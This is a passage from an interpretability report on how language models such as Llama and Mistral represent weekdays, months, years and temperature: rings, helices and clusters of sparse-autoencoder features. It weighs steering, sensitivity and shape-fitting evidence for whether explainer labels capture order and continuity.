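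Intervening on the ring from the SAE cluster also shifted the model toward the new answer. The researchers measured this as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found by clustering SAE features reached −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained directly on the prompts. At layer 6, the same plane reached −2.32, while the layer 8 probe had almost no effect (0.03). This is good evidence that the clustered features capture something the model relies on, not just a pattern in one set of prompts.

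The interventions by Engels and colleagues changed which day the model used as its starting point. A different starting day leads to a different answer however the model counts forward, so the interventions support a narrower claim than the one Engels and colleagues drew, which was that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the later Llama-3.1-8B also has rings for days and months but works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base ten and then converting 14 to February. A description of the weekday ring should therefore not claim that the model calculates by moving around it, unless an experiment has tested that step.

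### The case for a continuous cycle

A continuous ring would represent position in the week, with late Monday falling between Monday and Tuesday. Describing it would therefore take more than listing the seven days in order.

Engels and colleagues noted that their points mostly sat at the corners of a heptagon or dodecagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, early times moved the state towards the previous day and late times towards the next. The Mistral clusters also contained a few points from other words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

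Stronger evidence seemed to come from steering, which means changing a model's internal state and watching its output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days and averaged its layer 28 states by correct answer, which gave one point for each day. They drew a smooth closed curve through these points and moved the state along it in 50 steps between each pair of days. The output probability shifted steadily through the days in between, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they instead moved the state in a straight line between the same two endpoints, cutting across the ring, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

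They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities, which form a ring of their own because the model gives most of its probability to one day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours. To measure the distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, they used the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \rVert$$

Distances along the internal curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances through the internal space had lower correlations, at 0.89 and 0.53. Steering along the curve also kept the outputs closer to those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, their average distance from the output curve, on a related measure, was 0.34, compared with 0.93 for straight-line steering.

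This is convincing evidence that the order of the days matters to the output, but weaker evidence that the stretches of the curve between days mean anything. The 0.99 comes from comparing distances between the seven central points, so it would be just as high if no text ever put the model between two days. The curve between those points is interpolated. Goodfire, the interpretability company that released the code, describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle with a path fitted through them.

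One would also expect smooth outputs from steering so late, because layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model and little computation remains. Suppose, as a simplification, that the remaining layers are linear and that moving from Monday to Tuesday raises the log-odds of "Tuesday" over "Monday" from −4 to 4. Tuesday then has 12% of the two days' combined probability a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint and 88% at three quarters. The output changes smoothly even though the halfway state is a blend of the two endpoint states and may represent nothing.

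### Seven stable states

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, built the weekday curve in the same way but moved the state early in the model, at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. They did this at the day's token in sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps around the ring now had unequal effects. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, and this contrast grew as the change passed through later layers.

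These sentences matter to the result because, after a question about days, the model has to answer with one of seven words, which could by itself force a staircase at the output. Where the researchers measured the effect in these sentences, day names had 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the question format. When they removed all day names from the output calculation, the seven peaks became weaker but remained.

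The choice of layer explains at least part of the disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on the earlier question prompts and found steps when they steered at layer 2 and a smooth change at layer 28. The tests also differed in position, since the layer 2 test changed the token that names the day and the layer 28 test changed the token just before the answer. This difference in position was partly unavoidable, because the answer isn't available at the later token until about layer 18. Early steering shows how the model processes a named day, while late steering mostly shows how a nearly finished answer turns into probabilities.

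Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the state *y* at layer 28:

$$\lVert J \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2}$$

Earlier work had found that states which occur in ordinary text tend to be stable, with low sensitivity. A map of the ring and its surroundings showed seven regions of low sensitivity, each running outwards through one day like a spoke. The size of the effect varies a lot with how it is measured. For changes along the ring, sensitivity between days was 3.7 times that at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The researchers accept that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model uses, so this evidence would be weak by itself.

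### Looking for inputs between the days

If positions between days on the ring mean something, some text should move the model's state to them. Gupta and colleagues first tested the time of day, using sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Like Engels and colleagues, they found that early times shift the state towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. On an evenly spaced weekly clock, two times 22 hours apart would differ by about 47°, whereas shifts of up to 6.3° in each direction allow a difference of at most 12.6°. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

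A steering test then checked whether the small shifts had any effect. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along a direction that separates late times from early ones but points away from the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the weekday ring. This is the strongest evidence against a continuous weekly clock, since it doesn't depend on how one interprets sensitivity.

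Uncertainty between two days was another candidate. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the sentence became less certain. At an even split, the state was on average 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day firmly. The result was clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the pairs that matter most for a continuous ring, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly.

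The researchers collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to locate the ring and the other 32,799 to test it. The points for each day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, so many fell between days. To see why, the researchers replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread dropped to 0.23 and the points formed seven separate groups. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

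An explainer that received only the raw positions could easily mistakenly report a continuous band of states around the week. It would need the matched versions, which differ only in the day, to separate the effect of the day from that of the rest of the sentence.

Every excerpt ends in one of the seven day names, so the excerpts cannot show where "weekend" would fall, which was the clearest in-between point in the Mistral plots. "Weekend" could be an eighth separate state between Saturday and Sunday, or a mixture of those two features, so its presence would not make the ring continuous. But a description limited to seven days would leave it out.

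### Three descriptions of a ring

In all of these experiments, the days lie in calendar order around a loop. Any other claim in a description would need support from further tests.

| Structure | A description that fits | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic order among separate values | "The seven days in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday" | Neighbouring days have the most similar states |
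| A continuous cyclic variable | "Position in the week, so that late Monday lies between Monday and Tuesday" | Intermediate inputs land between the days, and moving the state there changes the output to match |
| A ring the model does not use for a given calculation | "The days form a ring, but the model counts forward by ordinary addition" | Interventions at the layer and token where the calculation happens |

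The first and third descriptions are compatible, and both are probably true of Llama-3.1-8B. The second has little support for weekdays. An explainer shown a ring in a plot may well choose it anyway, because "cyclic position in the week" sounds like a natural summary. Running all seven day names through the model would not correct the mistake, because the resulting tuning curve would have only seven points and no information about the gaps between them.

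Weekdays may also be unusually discrete. Text names seven days and seldom anything in between, and Gupta and colleagues note that this could make separate states more likely. They leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work. Text mentions many intermediate temperatures and dates, so a model would benefit more from representing them.

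## Years and temperature: features that each cover part of a range

Bhalla and colleagues studied temperatures and years in Llama3.1-8B, and their work comes closest to showing how real labels describe a scale. Two of the features they found cover opposite ends of the temperature range. Each label fits its feature's end, and neither mentions a range.

### Sentences that differ in one value

The researchers wrote a sentence template for each concept and changed only the value. For temperature, they put 150 values into "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", and for years they put 199 into "The date is …". They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each sentence, at layer 19 of 32. The states for temperatures lay along a line, and those for years lay along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring.

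Position on the temperature line affects what the model writes next. The researchers added ", which is" to a sentence, moved the model's internal state along the line in small steps, and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities shifted smoothly with position.

They also trained SAEs of five types on 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The types differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. For example, the standard type uses a penalty, while the TopK type keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the internal states. Running the template sentences through an SAE amounts to a sweep and gives every feature a tuning curve.

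### Two ends of the temperature range

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same work, gives the two temperature labels. The feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the range, and the one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other.

Readers can put these two labels in order because they already know that cold is below hot. But the labels don't give enough information to sketch either feature's tuning curve. They don't show whether either feature fires at 50°F, whether the heat feature fires more strongly at 110°F than at 95°F, or whether other features cover the temperatures in between. They also aren't evidence that the model represents cold and heat as parts of one scale, since a dictionary could just as well contain them as two separate topics.

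Both labels mention effects of temperature, which the template sentences do not. This is probably because labels normally come from ordinary text, where the passages that activate these features most strongly describe frozen pipes and heatwaves more often than thermometer readings. If so, the explainer saw few of the numbers that would have shown the scale. The template sentences contain every temperature, but they would not show that the cold feature also responds to frozen pipes. An explainer would need both kinds of input to describe what the feature is about and how it varies.

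Goodfire chose the two labels as an illustration, so they cannot show how often explainers omit a scale.

### Last digits and decades

The last-digit and decade features mentioned earlier appear in plots of the ten most relevant year features in each SAE, and most of the SAEs have both kinds.

As in the toy corpus, top-activating examples would probably lead to reasonable labels for both decade features (such as "the 1970s") and last-digit features (such as "years ending in 7").

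The label "years ending in 7" might still be too narrow. Llama's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts long numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so 1977 becomes "197", which identifies the decade, and "7". The template ends with the year, and the researchers recorded the state at the last token, which is just the "7". A feature that responds to the token "7" in any long number would therefore peak every ten years in this sweep, and it might fire equally well on "flight 2047". The ten-year pattern would still be real, but the feature may have nothing to do with time. Testing this would require other text, because every sentence in the sweep is about a date.

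Temperature offers no such shortcut. Its template ends with the word "outside", so the model must carry the temperature forward from an earlier token.

The 199 years span about 20 decades, so 20 decade features and ten last-digit features would together be enough to tell all the years apart. Giving each year its own feature would take 199. An explainer with access to the whole set could report "years, represented by decade and last digit". The description "years in order" would leave out the repetition, and "a ten-year cycle" would leave out the decades.

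### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same few features fire at every point, and their relative strengths give the position. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and the others are inactive there. In dilution, several features fire at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

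The consequences for labels in the last column below are inferred from these definitions. Bhalla and colleagues did not test them.

| Representation | Features active at one temperature | Likely labels from single features |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | The same few at every temperature | "Temperatures" for each of them |
| Shattering | One, with a different one for each stretch | "Freezing weather", "mild weather", "heatwaves" |
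| Dilution | Several, changing gradually along the range | Overlapping labels such as "cold weather" and "winter conditions" |

Under compact capture, wider sampling could reveal the order. Under shattering, the explainer would need to see the features together. Under dilution, it would need both, and the features also get near-duplicate labels that make a large group look like repetition.

To see what determines which of the three outcomes occurs, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles and helices, with four shapes added together in each sample. They varied the number of features allowed to fire at once from 3 to 25. The smallest numbers led to shattering, intermediate ones to compact capture, and the largest to dilution.

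The researchers picked features for each manifold in Llama one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. Under compact capture, three well-chosen features would be enough for a helix, because a helix fits in three dimensions. But averaged over manifolds and SAEs, the reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number compact capture would need. They concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds, so the hardest case for an explainer may also be the usual one.

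Because of this spread over many features, Goodfire warns that labels for single features can mislead. The warning is based on geometry, not a count of wrong labels. The temperature example supports only a milder version, since Goodfire describes such labels as possibly "locally accurate". But a label could also give a false meaning. Suppose a feature covers 65 to 75°F and its strongest passages describe picnics and open windows. An explainer might label it "outdoor leisure", and people would then have little reason to look for it on a temperature scale.

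### Finding the group from firing patterns

Someone has to find a group of features before an explainer can describe it. Engels and colleagues looked for features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that direction is a poor guide, because features that act as coordinates may be at right angles to each other, and features that cover distant parts of the same curve may point in different directions.

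Their alternative looks only at when features fire. It records each feature as on (*s* = 1) or off (*s* = −1) and fits an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term *h<sub>i</sub>* accounts for how often feature *i* fires overall. The coupling *J<sub>ij</sub>* is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after the model has accounted for all the other features. Without this adjustment, two features could appear coupled just because both follow a third.

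A strong coupling of either sign counts as evidence of shared structure. Two features that help to encode the same position fire together, while "cold" and "hot" features exclude each other because one reading cannot be both. The researchers also define a score for the balance of signs in a group *G*, which is the average sign over all its pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab})$$

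A score near 1 in a small group indicates compact capture, a score near −1 in a large group indicates shattering, and a score closer to 0 in a large group indicates dilution.

An invented example shows how the couplings behave. Suppose that in 100 temperature sentences, "cold" and "chilly" features fire together 30 times, each fires alone 10 times, and neither fires in the other 50. For just two features, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of an odds ratio:

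$$J = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{first only}}\; n_{\text{second only}}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{30 \times 50}{10 \times 10} \approx 0.68$$

If the "cold" and "hot" features fire together once, each fires alone 39 times, and both are inactive 21 times, their coupling is −1.07. The signs of the couplings show which features are neighbours.

The signs can change with the text, however. If a million tokens unrelated to temperature are added, and none of these features fires on them, the coupling between "cold" and "hot" becomes +1.62. Two features this rare would almost never fire together by chance, so a single coincidence now counts as a positive association. The coupling between "cold" and "chilly" rises to 3.15, so the neighbours are still more strongly coupled. The negative sign would return if the dictionary also contained a feature that fired on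 every temperature sentence, because the model would account for that feature. Anyone inferring exclusion from couplings fitted to ordinary text therefore needs to check which other features the fit includes.

After fitting the couplings, the pipeline looks for communities, which are sets of features more strongly linked to each other than to other features. It then checks whether a few dimensions account for most of the activity in each set, as they should for a curve or surface.

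The algorithm uses the absolute values of the couplings, which makes sense for finding members but discards the signs, and the signs could be the best evidence of order. For example, if four features cover cold, chilly, warm and hot weather, and only neighbours attract each other, then three pairs are positive and three are negative. The score *ρ* is therefore 0, and it would still be 0 if the features were in a different order. With the full table of signed couplings, an explainer could start at "cold" and follow the positive links to "hot". The table could also help distinguish a line from a loop, because on a loop the first and last features would attract each other too. Nobody appears to have given an explainer such a table.

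### How far to trust the groups

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether two features belong together. They took three features each for colours, days and temperature, which gives 9 pairs within concepts and 27 pairs across them. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that the other does, separated the two kinds of pair most clearly. Similarity of direction and correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them.

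The test used only nine features, and the selection method may have made direction look less useful than it is. If the researchers chose features one at a time, as in their reconstruction test, each new feature had to explain what the previous ones had missed, which favours features with different directions. The result is a good reason to look at firing patterns, but it doesn't show that direction is useless, since Engels and colleagues found weekday rings by grouping features with similar directions.

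The Ising pipeline recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from one SAE with 32,768 features, without being given those groups in advance. It also found a scale that tracks uncertainty in scientific text through the degree of measurement error and imprecision. This is encouraging because the researchers had not been looking for that scale and no one had written a template for it.

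The researchers nevertheless describe such recovery as an unreliable workaround. Many features respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of which features fire together. In theory, compact capture and shattering should both produce clear communities but dilution should not, which is why the pipeline needs the extra check on dimensions. The method is therefore weakest on the kind of representation the researchers found in Llama.

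Outside evidence is mixed. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried Ising-style couplings and other groupings on SAEs for vision models "without great success". They also ran a controlled test on artificial data with 128 known concepts, half of them curved, and measured how much of each concept's variance a method recovered, first when the concepts appeared independently and then when they tended to appear together.

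| Method | Independent concepts | Concepts that appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Groups found with a method called ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Groups from partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks learned during training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlations, like Ising couplings, measure the link between two features after accounting for the other features. Their performance fell much less than ValuePCA's when concepts appeared together. This supports the reasoning behind the Ising method, even though Jerpelea and Ananthram had little success with it on real models.

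Grouping features can also split a scale into pieces. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) linked features of a driving model whenever the correlation between their on-off patterns passed 0.35. This produced four clusters of 27 to 64 features each. Two corresponded to left and right turns, and the other two to driving straight at low and high speed. The study reasonably counts this as recovering speed, a continuous factor. But an explainer that received one cluster at a time would describe slow and fast driving separately, so the temperature problem would recur with clusters instead of single features. Linking features only by positive correlation makes such a split likely, because features for slow and fast driving rarely fire together.

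### Labels for whole groups

An explainer given all the temperature features could provide more information than any single label does. It could name the variable, order the features, and note where they overlap. Researchers have labelled groups of features in several ways, but none of these projects tested whether the labels describe a scale or a cycle.

The simplest approach is to label a group of features with keywords. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool that sorts SAE features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters and labels each cluster with its five most distinctive keywords. For a temperature cluster, these might be "weather", "cold", "heat", "snow" and "summer". The list would improve on the two separate labels by covering both ends of the range, but a list of keywords cannot show that one feature takes over from another as the temperature rises.

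*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that group descriptions can be useful. The researchers studied how a model's behaviour changed while it trained to play the board game Diplomacy. They used a language model to group features with similar existing explanations, and turned groups and single features into hypotheses about the changes. Judge models then saw two samples of play and guessed which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis. The guesses improved significantly with 26 of the 29 hypotheses from groups, compared with 9 of the 20 from single features.

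Some of this difference may come from a filter that removed uninteresting features before grouping. More importantly for order, the groups came from existing explanations, so any detail missing from those explanations was unavailable for grouping. A language model might well group "Cold weather and its effects" with the extreme heat label because both are about weather. It would have no evidence about which temperatures activate each feature, or how strongly.

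The closest thing to a label for a scale comes from a method that doesn't start from SAE features. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten axes along which its states vary. GPT-5-mini identified a region's theme from 25 passages. It then labelled the two ends of each axis separately, each from the 12 passages furthest along in that direction. The researchers checked its annotations against those of graduate students.

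Applied to temperature, this could give an axis with "cold weather" at one end and "extreme heat" at the other, which already conveys that the two are opposites. But the explainer receives no passages from the middle of the axis, so it cannot distinguish a gradual scale from two separate clusters. One region may also cover only part of a scale, since Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring regions often cover parts of a broader concept, such as emotions.

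Another solution is to learn groups from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together. The size of a block's activation shows whether a concept is present, and the mix of directions within the block shows where on the manifold the input lies. On artificial data, individual blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance in known shapes, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. The tests on real networks used image models. In one of them, described in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun), a single block covers the full rotation of a curve, whereas neurons and SAE features each respond to parts of it. Part of the block repeats every 180 degrees, a cycle that a list of preferred angles would not make obvious.

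Blocks don't remove the grouping problem entirely. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that a shape sometimes splits across two blocks. A modified rule for selecting blocks raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% in their hardest artificial test.

With either blocks or groups of SAE features, an explainer could receive passages sorted by position on the manifold instead of by activation strength. Sampling by position would cover the whole range, which quantile sampling does not guarantee, and it would work for the uncertainty scale, which has no measured values to sort by. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes for days and colours most faithfully by projecting internal states onto the space spanned by a group's directions, which provides a starting point. They also found that different SAEs agree closely on positions within a concept even when their individual features don't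 match, so a description of the group might hold for more than one SAE.

However, sorting by position requires choosing a shape. Along a temperature line, the passages would run from cold to hot. If someone sorted weekdays along a straight axis through Monday, the ring would fold flat, with Tuesday next to Sunday and Wednesday next to Saturday. The examples would then form a scale from Monday to Thursday and Friday, and the explainer could not discover the loop from their order.

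## Temporal concepts: testing whether a line, a circle or clusters fit best

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to test a manifold's shape. The method, SMDS, searches a model's internal states for several candidate shapes and ranks them by how well they fit held-out data. For dates, times and durations, it mostly found the expected shapes. The ranking is much less informative for concepts with only a few values, such as seasons and weekdays.

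### A shape as a set of distances

The researcher describes a shape by stating how far apart the labelled values should be. For months, three candidates would give these distances:

| Shape | January to February | January to July | January to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Circle, counted in steps around the rim | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Clusters with no order | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method then looks for a linear projection *W* of the internal states *x* that reproduces the distances *d* between their labels *y*. The objective is to minimise

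$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\right)^2$$

Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, so Tiblias and colleagues use a shortcut. They first place one ideal point per example so that the distances between points match the stated distances, then fit *W* by regression from the states to those points. They project everything into three dimensions.

To score a shape, they apply *W* to held-out states and compute the stress, which is the squared error in the distances relative to their total squared size:

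$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W\hat{x}_i - W\hat{x}_j\rVert - \hat{d}_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\hat{d}_{ij}^2}$$

Suppose the states for the twelve months form a flat, evenly spaced circle. A circle then fits with a stress of 0, provided that distances are measured straight across it rather than around the rim. The best-fitting line has a stress of 0.26, and it puts March and April on the same spot and January and December 2 steps apart instead of 11. These stress values are this report's own calculations and ignore noise. A program could therefore reject "months from January to December along a scale" without anyone looking at a plot.

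### Shapes for dates, durations and times

Each prompt had three sentences about different people, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The label was the date, time or duration that belonged to the correct answer. Tiblias and colleagues mainly studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2b, but also tested the base versions and two larger Llama models. They fitted the shapes to at most 500 correctly answered prompts for each model and task.

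The comparison covered seven shapes, and the table gives the scores of four of them for the Llama-3.2-3B instruction-tuned model, averaged over 500 resamplings of the data. Scores are −log *S*, where *S* is the stress, so higher is better. A score of 2.27 corresponds to a stress of about 0.10.

| Label | Line | Logarithmic line | Circle | Clusters | Best of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.27 | 0.46 | Circle |
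| Time of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.89 | Circle |
| Duration, from a day to four years | 1.87 | 2.94 | 1.87 | 1.16 | Logarithmic line |
| Frequency, from daily to every six years | 1.81 | 3.57 | 1.78 | 1.12 | Logarithmic line |
| Date of a historical event, 1900 to 2000 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 0.58 | Semicircle (1.99) |
| Season | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.52 | 6.85 | Clusters |
| Part of the day | 6.45 | 6.46 | 6.94 | 6.98 | Clusters |

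On a logarithmic line, equal ratios get equal spacing, so a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and half a year. Tiblias and colleagues caution that they chose durations with roughly that spacing, which may have produced the pattern. The same shape usually fit best across the instruction-tuned models, including the larger ones.

The shape also depended on the question. The prompts about seasons used the same kind of sentences as those about dates, but ended with a cue such as "The only person that moved the lawn in fall is". At the end of these prompts, the ring of dates had separated into groups by season. A label like "dates in a yearly cycle" may therefore be right at one token and wrong a few tokens later, so an explainer would need to report where in the text it found the shape.

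### Why the winner may not settle the shape

For dates, the circle scored only slightly better than a semicircle (2.27 against 2.15), even though the semicircle puts 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends. The two shapes agree on most pairs of dates. If dates are spread evenly over the year, three quarters of random pairs are less than half a year apart, and for those pairs the distance increases with the number of days in both shapes. Only the remaining quarter can show whether the year closes into a loop. It would make sense to score those pairs separately, since the loop is what the label would add.

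The resampling does not remove this difficulty. Tiblias and colleagues found that the best shape beat all the others by a statistically significant margin in every task but one. However, with 500 resamplings, even a small difference becomes significant if it is stable, so the test does little to show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

The best-scoring shape also sometimes fits poorly. Shuffling the labels among the prompts, a control that should destroy any structure, lowered the circle's score for dates from 1.93 to 1.00. For time of day, the score fell only from 1.21 to 0.99. The same model had a clear ring at the token that gives the time, but hardly any of it remained at the end of the prompt. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, a circle scored best for the dates of historical events, although a circle would make 1900 and 2000 neighbours, but every shape fit poorly there,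 with scores below 0.9.

The scores also barely distinguish between shapes when a concept has few values. One variant only divided dates into warm and cold months. Six of the seven shapes received identical scores, because two groups have only one distance between them and almost any shape can match it. Using four seasons helps little, because a linear projection can move four group centres to any four positions, as long as no centre lies in the plane through the other three. This is probably why six of the seven shapes scored above 6 for seasons, with a stress of about 0.002 or less. The seventh measures distance in steps around the rim, and no arrangement of four points can match those distances exactly. The scores are good evidence that the model separates the seasons into tight groups but, even though "clusters" came first, only weak evidence that the groups have no order.

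The same argument applies to seven weekdays or twelve months, because internal states have thousands of dimensions. In principle, a projection could arrange the weekday centres alphabetically and still fit new sentences about the same seven days. The shuffled control would not reveal this, because it breaks the link between states and labels altogether instead of putting the days in a wrong order. A stricter test would leave out a whole day, fit the projection to the other six, and check where the missing day lands. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) took this approach with probes for ordered concepts and reported high accuracy, but noted that six examples are very few to fit. The problem is smaller for dates, because with 450 training prompts spread evenly over 365 dates, about three in ten held-out dates would be new to the projection.

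Clusters have the opposite problem when a concept has many values. In three dimensions, at most four points can all be the same distance from each other, so the cluster shape could never have fitted 365 dates. Seven tight groups in calendar order would count as a circle, so SMDS can't show whether the weekday ring is continuous.

### Fit and use

A shape can fit well in a model that makes little use of it, as with GPT-2's weekday ring. Dates in Qwen2.5-3B fit a circle better than those in Llama-3.2-3B (2.86 against 2.27), yet only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered the questions better than chance. Among those Llama models, better fit went with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51), but across the three main models it did not.

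Tiblias and colleagues also tested directly whether Llama uses the dimensions that SMDS had picked out. They added random noise to only those dimensions in the first layer, at the token that completes the date or time. Accuracy fell even when they disturbed just two dimensions, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model clearly needs the information in the SMDS dimensions, but the test doesn't show whether it needs the ring, because noise would blur dates along a line just as badly. Testing the shape would require moving a date around the ring and checking that the answers change in calendar order.

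### From a proposed order to a score

SMDS is useful for an explainer because it separates proposing an order from checking it. A language model can describe many orderings, but it may choose one because it sounds plausible. With SMDS, it could write each proposed ordering as a rule for distances, and a program could score all the rules on the same states.

Months can be arranged in at least two sensible ways. The calendar places April and October half a year apart, while an ordering by warmth places them close together. If an explainer proposed both, comparing their scores could show which one better fits the model's internal states. Alphabetical order would be a control that should fail. To describe a group of SAE features, the program could first rebuild the internal states from that group alone, as Engels and colleagues did for their plots, and then fit the shapes to the rebuilt states.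 Combining an explainer with shape fitting is a suggestion, as Tiblias and colleagues drew their seven shapes from earlier research without an explainer.

SMDS can only rank the shapes someone proposes, so the right shape has to be among them. In a further test on the locations of cities, a sphere scored 2.29 for Llama-3.2-3B and the next best shape scored 2.12. Without the sphere, that second shape would have ranked first, and the ranking would not have shown that a better one existed.

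Years are an example closer to the labels discussed so far. None of the seven shapes repeats every ten years, so none could have detected the helix that Bhalla and colleagues found. An explainer that suspected a ten-year pattern could propose the distance

$$d(y_i, y_j)^2 = a^2\,(y_i - y_j)^2 + 4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(y_i - y_j)}{10}\right)$$

The first term grows with the number of years between two dates, the second returns to zero every ten years, and *a* sets their relative weight. If this rule predicted held-out years clearly better than a straight line did, the label should mention both the order and the ten-year cycle.

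SMDS also needs a number for every example. Dates can be used directly, but other scales have no ready-made numbers. Scientific passages, for instance, don't come with a number for how uncertain they are. The explainer could rate the passages itself, say from 0 to 10, but a poor fit might then only reflect bad ratings.

### Labels for clusters that may be curved

Current labelling requires much less, even in work that looks for curved structures. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts without assuming that each is a single direction. They took the internal states of 100,000 tokens at each layer, compressed them to 50 dimensions while keeping close neighbours together, and treated each dense region as one concept. These regions can curve or form loops.

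The experiments compared these concepts across layers, languages, training stages and nine versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Tulu models. Qwen models of different sizes grouped tokens in similar ways, but their groupings had much less in common with Llama's. In the Tulu models, the first stage of fine-tuning changed the concepts more than later stages did. None of the experiments tested whether a particular concept was a line, a ring or something else.

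The explainer, Mistral-Small-24B, received up to 20 of a cluster's most frequent tokens, four example contexts and the model's ten most frequent predictions for the next token. The prompt specified a label of two to six words "naming what these tokens have in common". The labels included "Month names" and "Year numbers".

Like the Delphi prompt, this prompt requires the explainer to describe only what the examples share, and it gives no information about where the tokens lie within the cluster. This is a bigger obstacle than the word limit, since "months in calendar order" has only four words. A second prompt was used to sort the concepts into semantic, syntactic, mixed and unclear, with no category for order.

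Specht and colleagues intended the labels as an aid to inspection, and "Month names" is adequate for that. The labels play no part in finding or comparing the clusters. However, "Month names" is not detailed enough to show what training changed. Two successive versions of the Tulu model each had a cluster with this label, and the two clusters matched closely. The match depends on how strongly tokens belong to each cluster, so it does not show that the months kept the same arrangement within the cluster. Fitting the same candidate shapes to both clusters, with some months left out, would help test whether they did.

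### Explainers that read internal states directly

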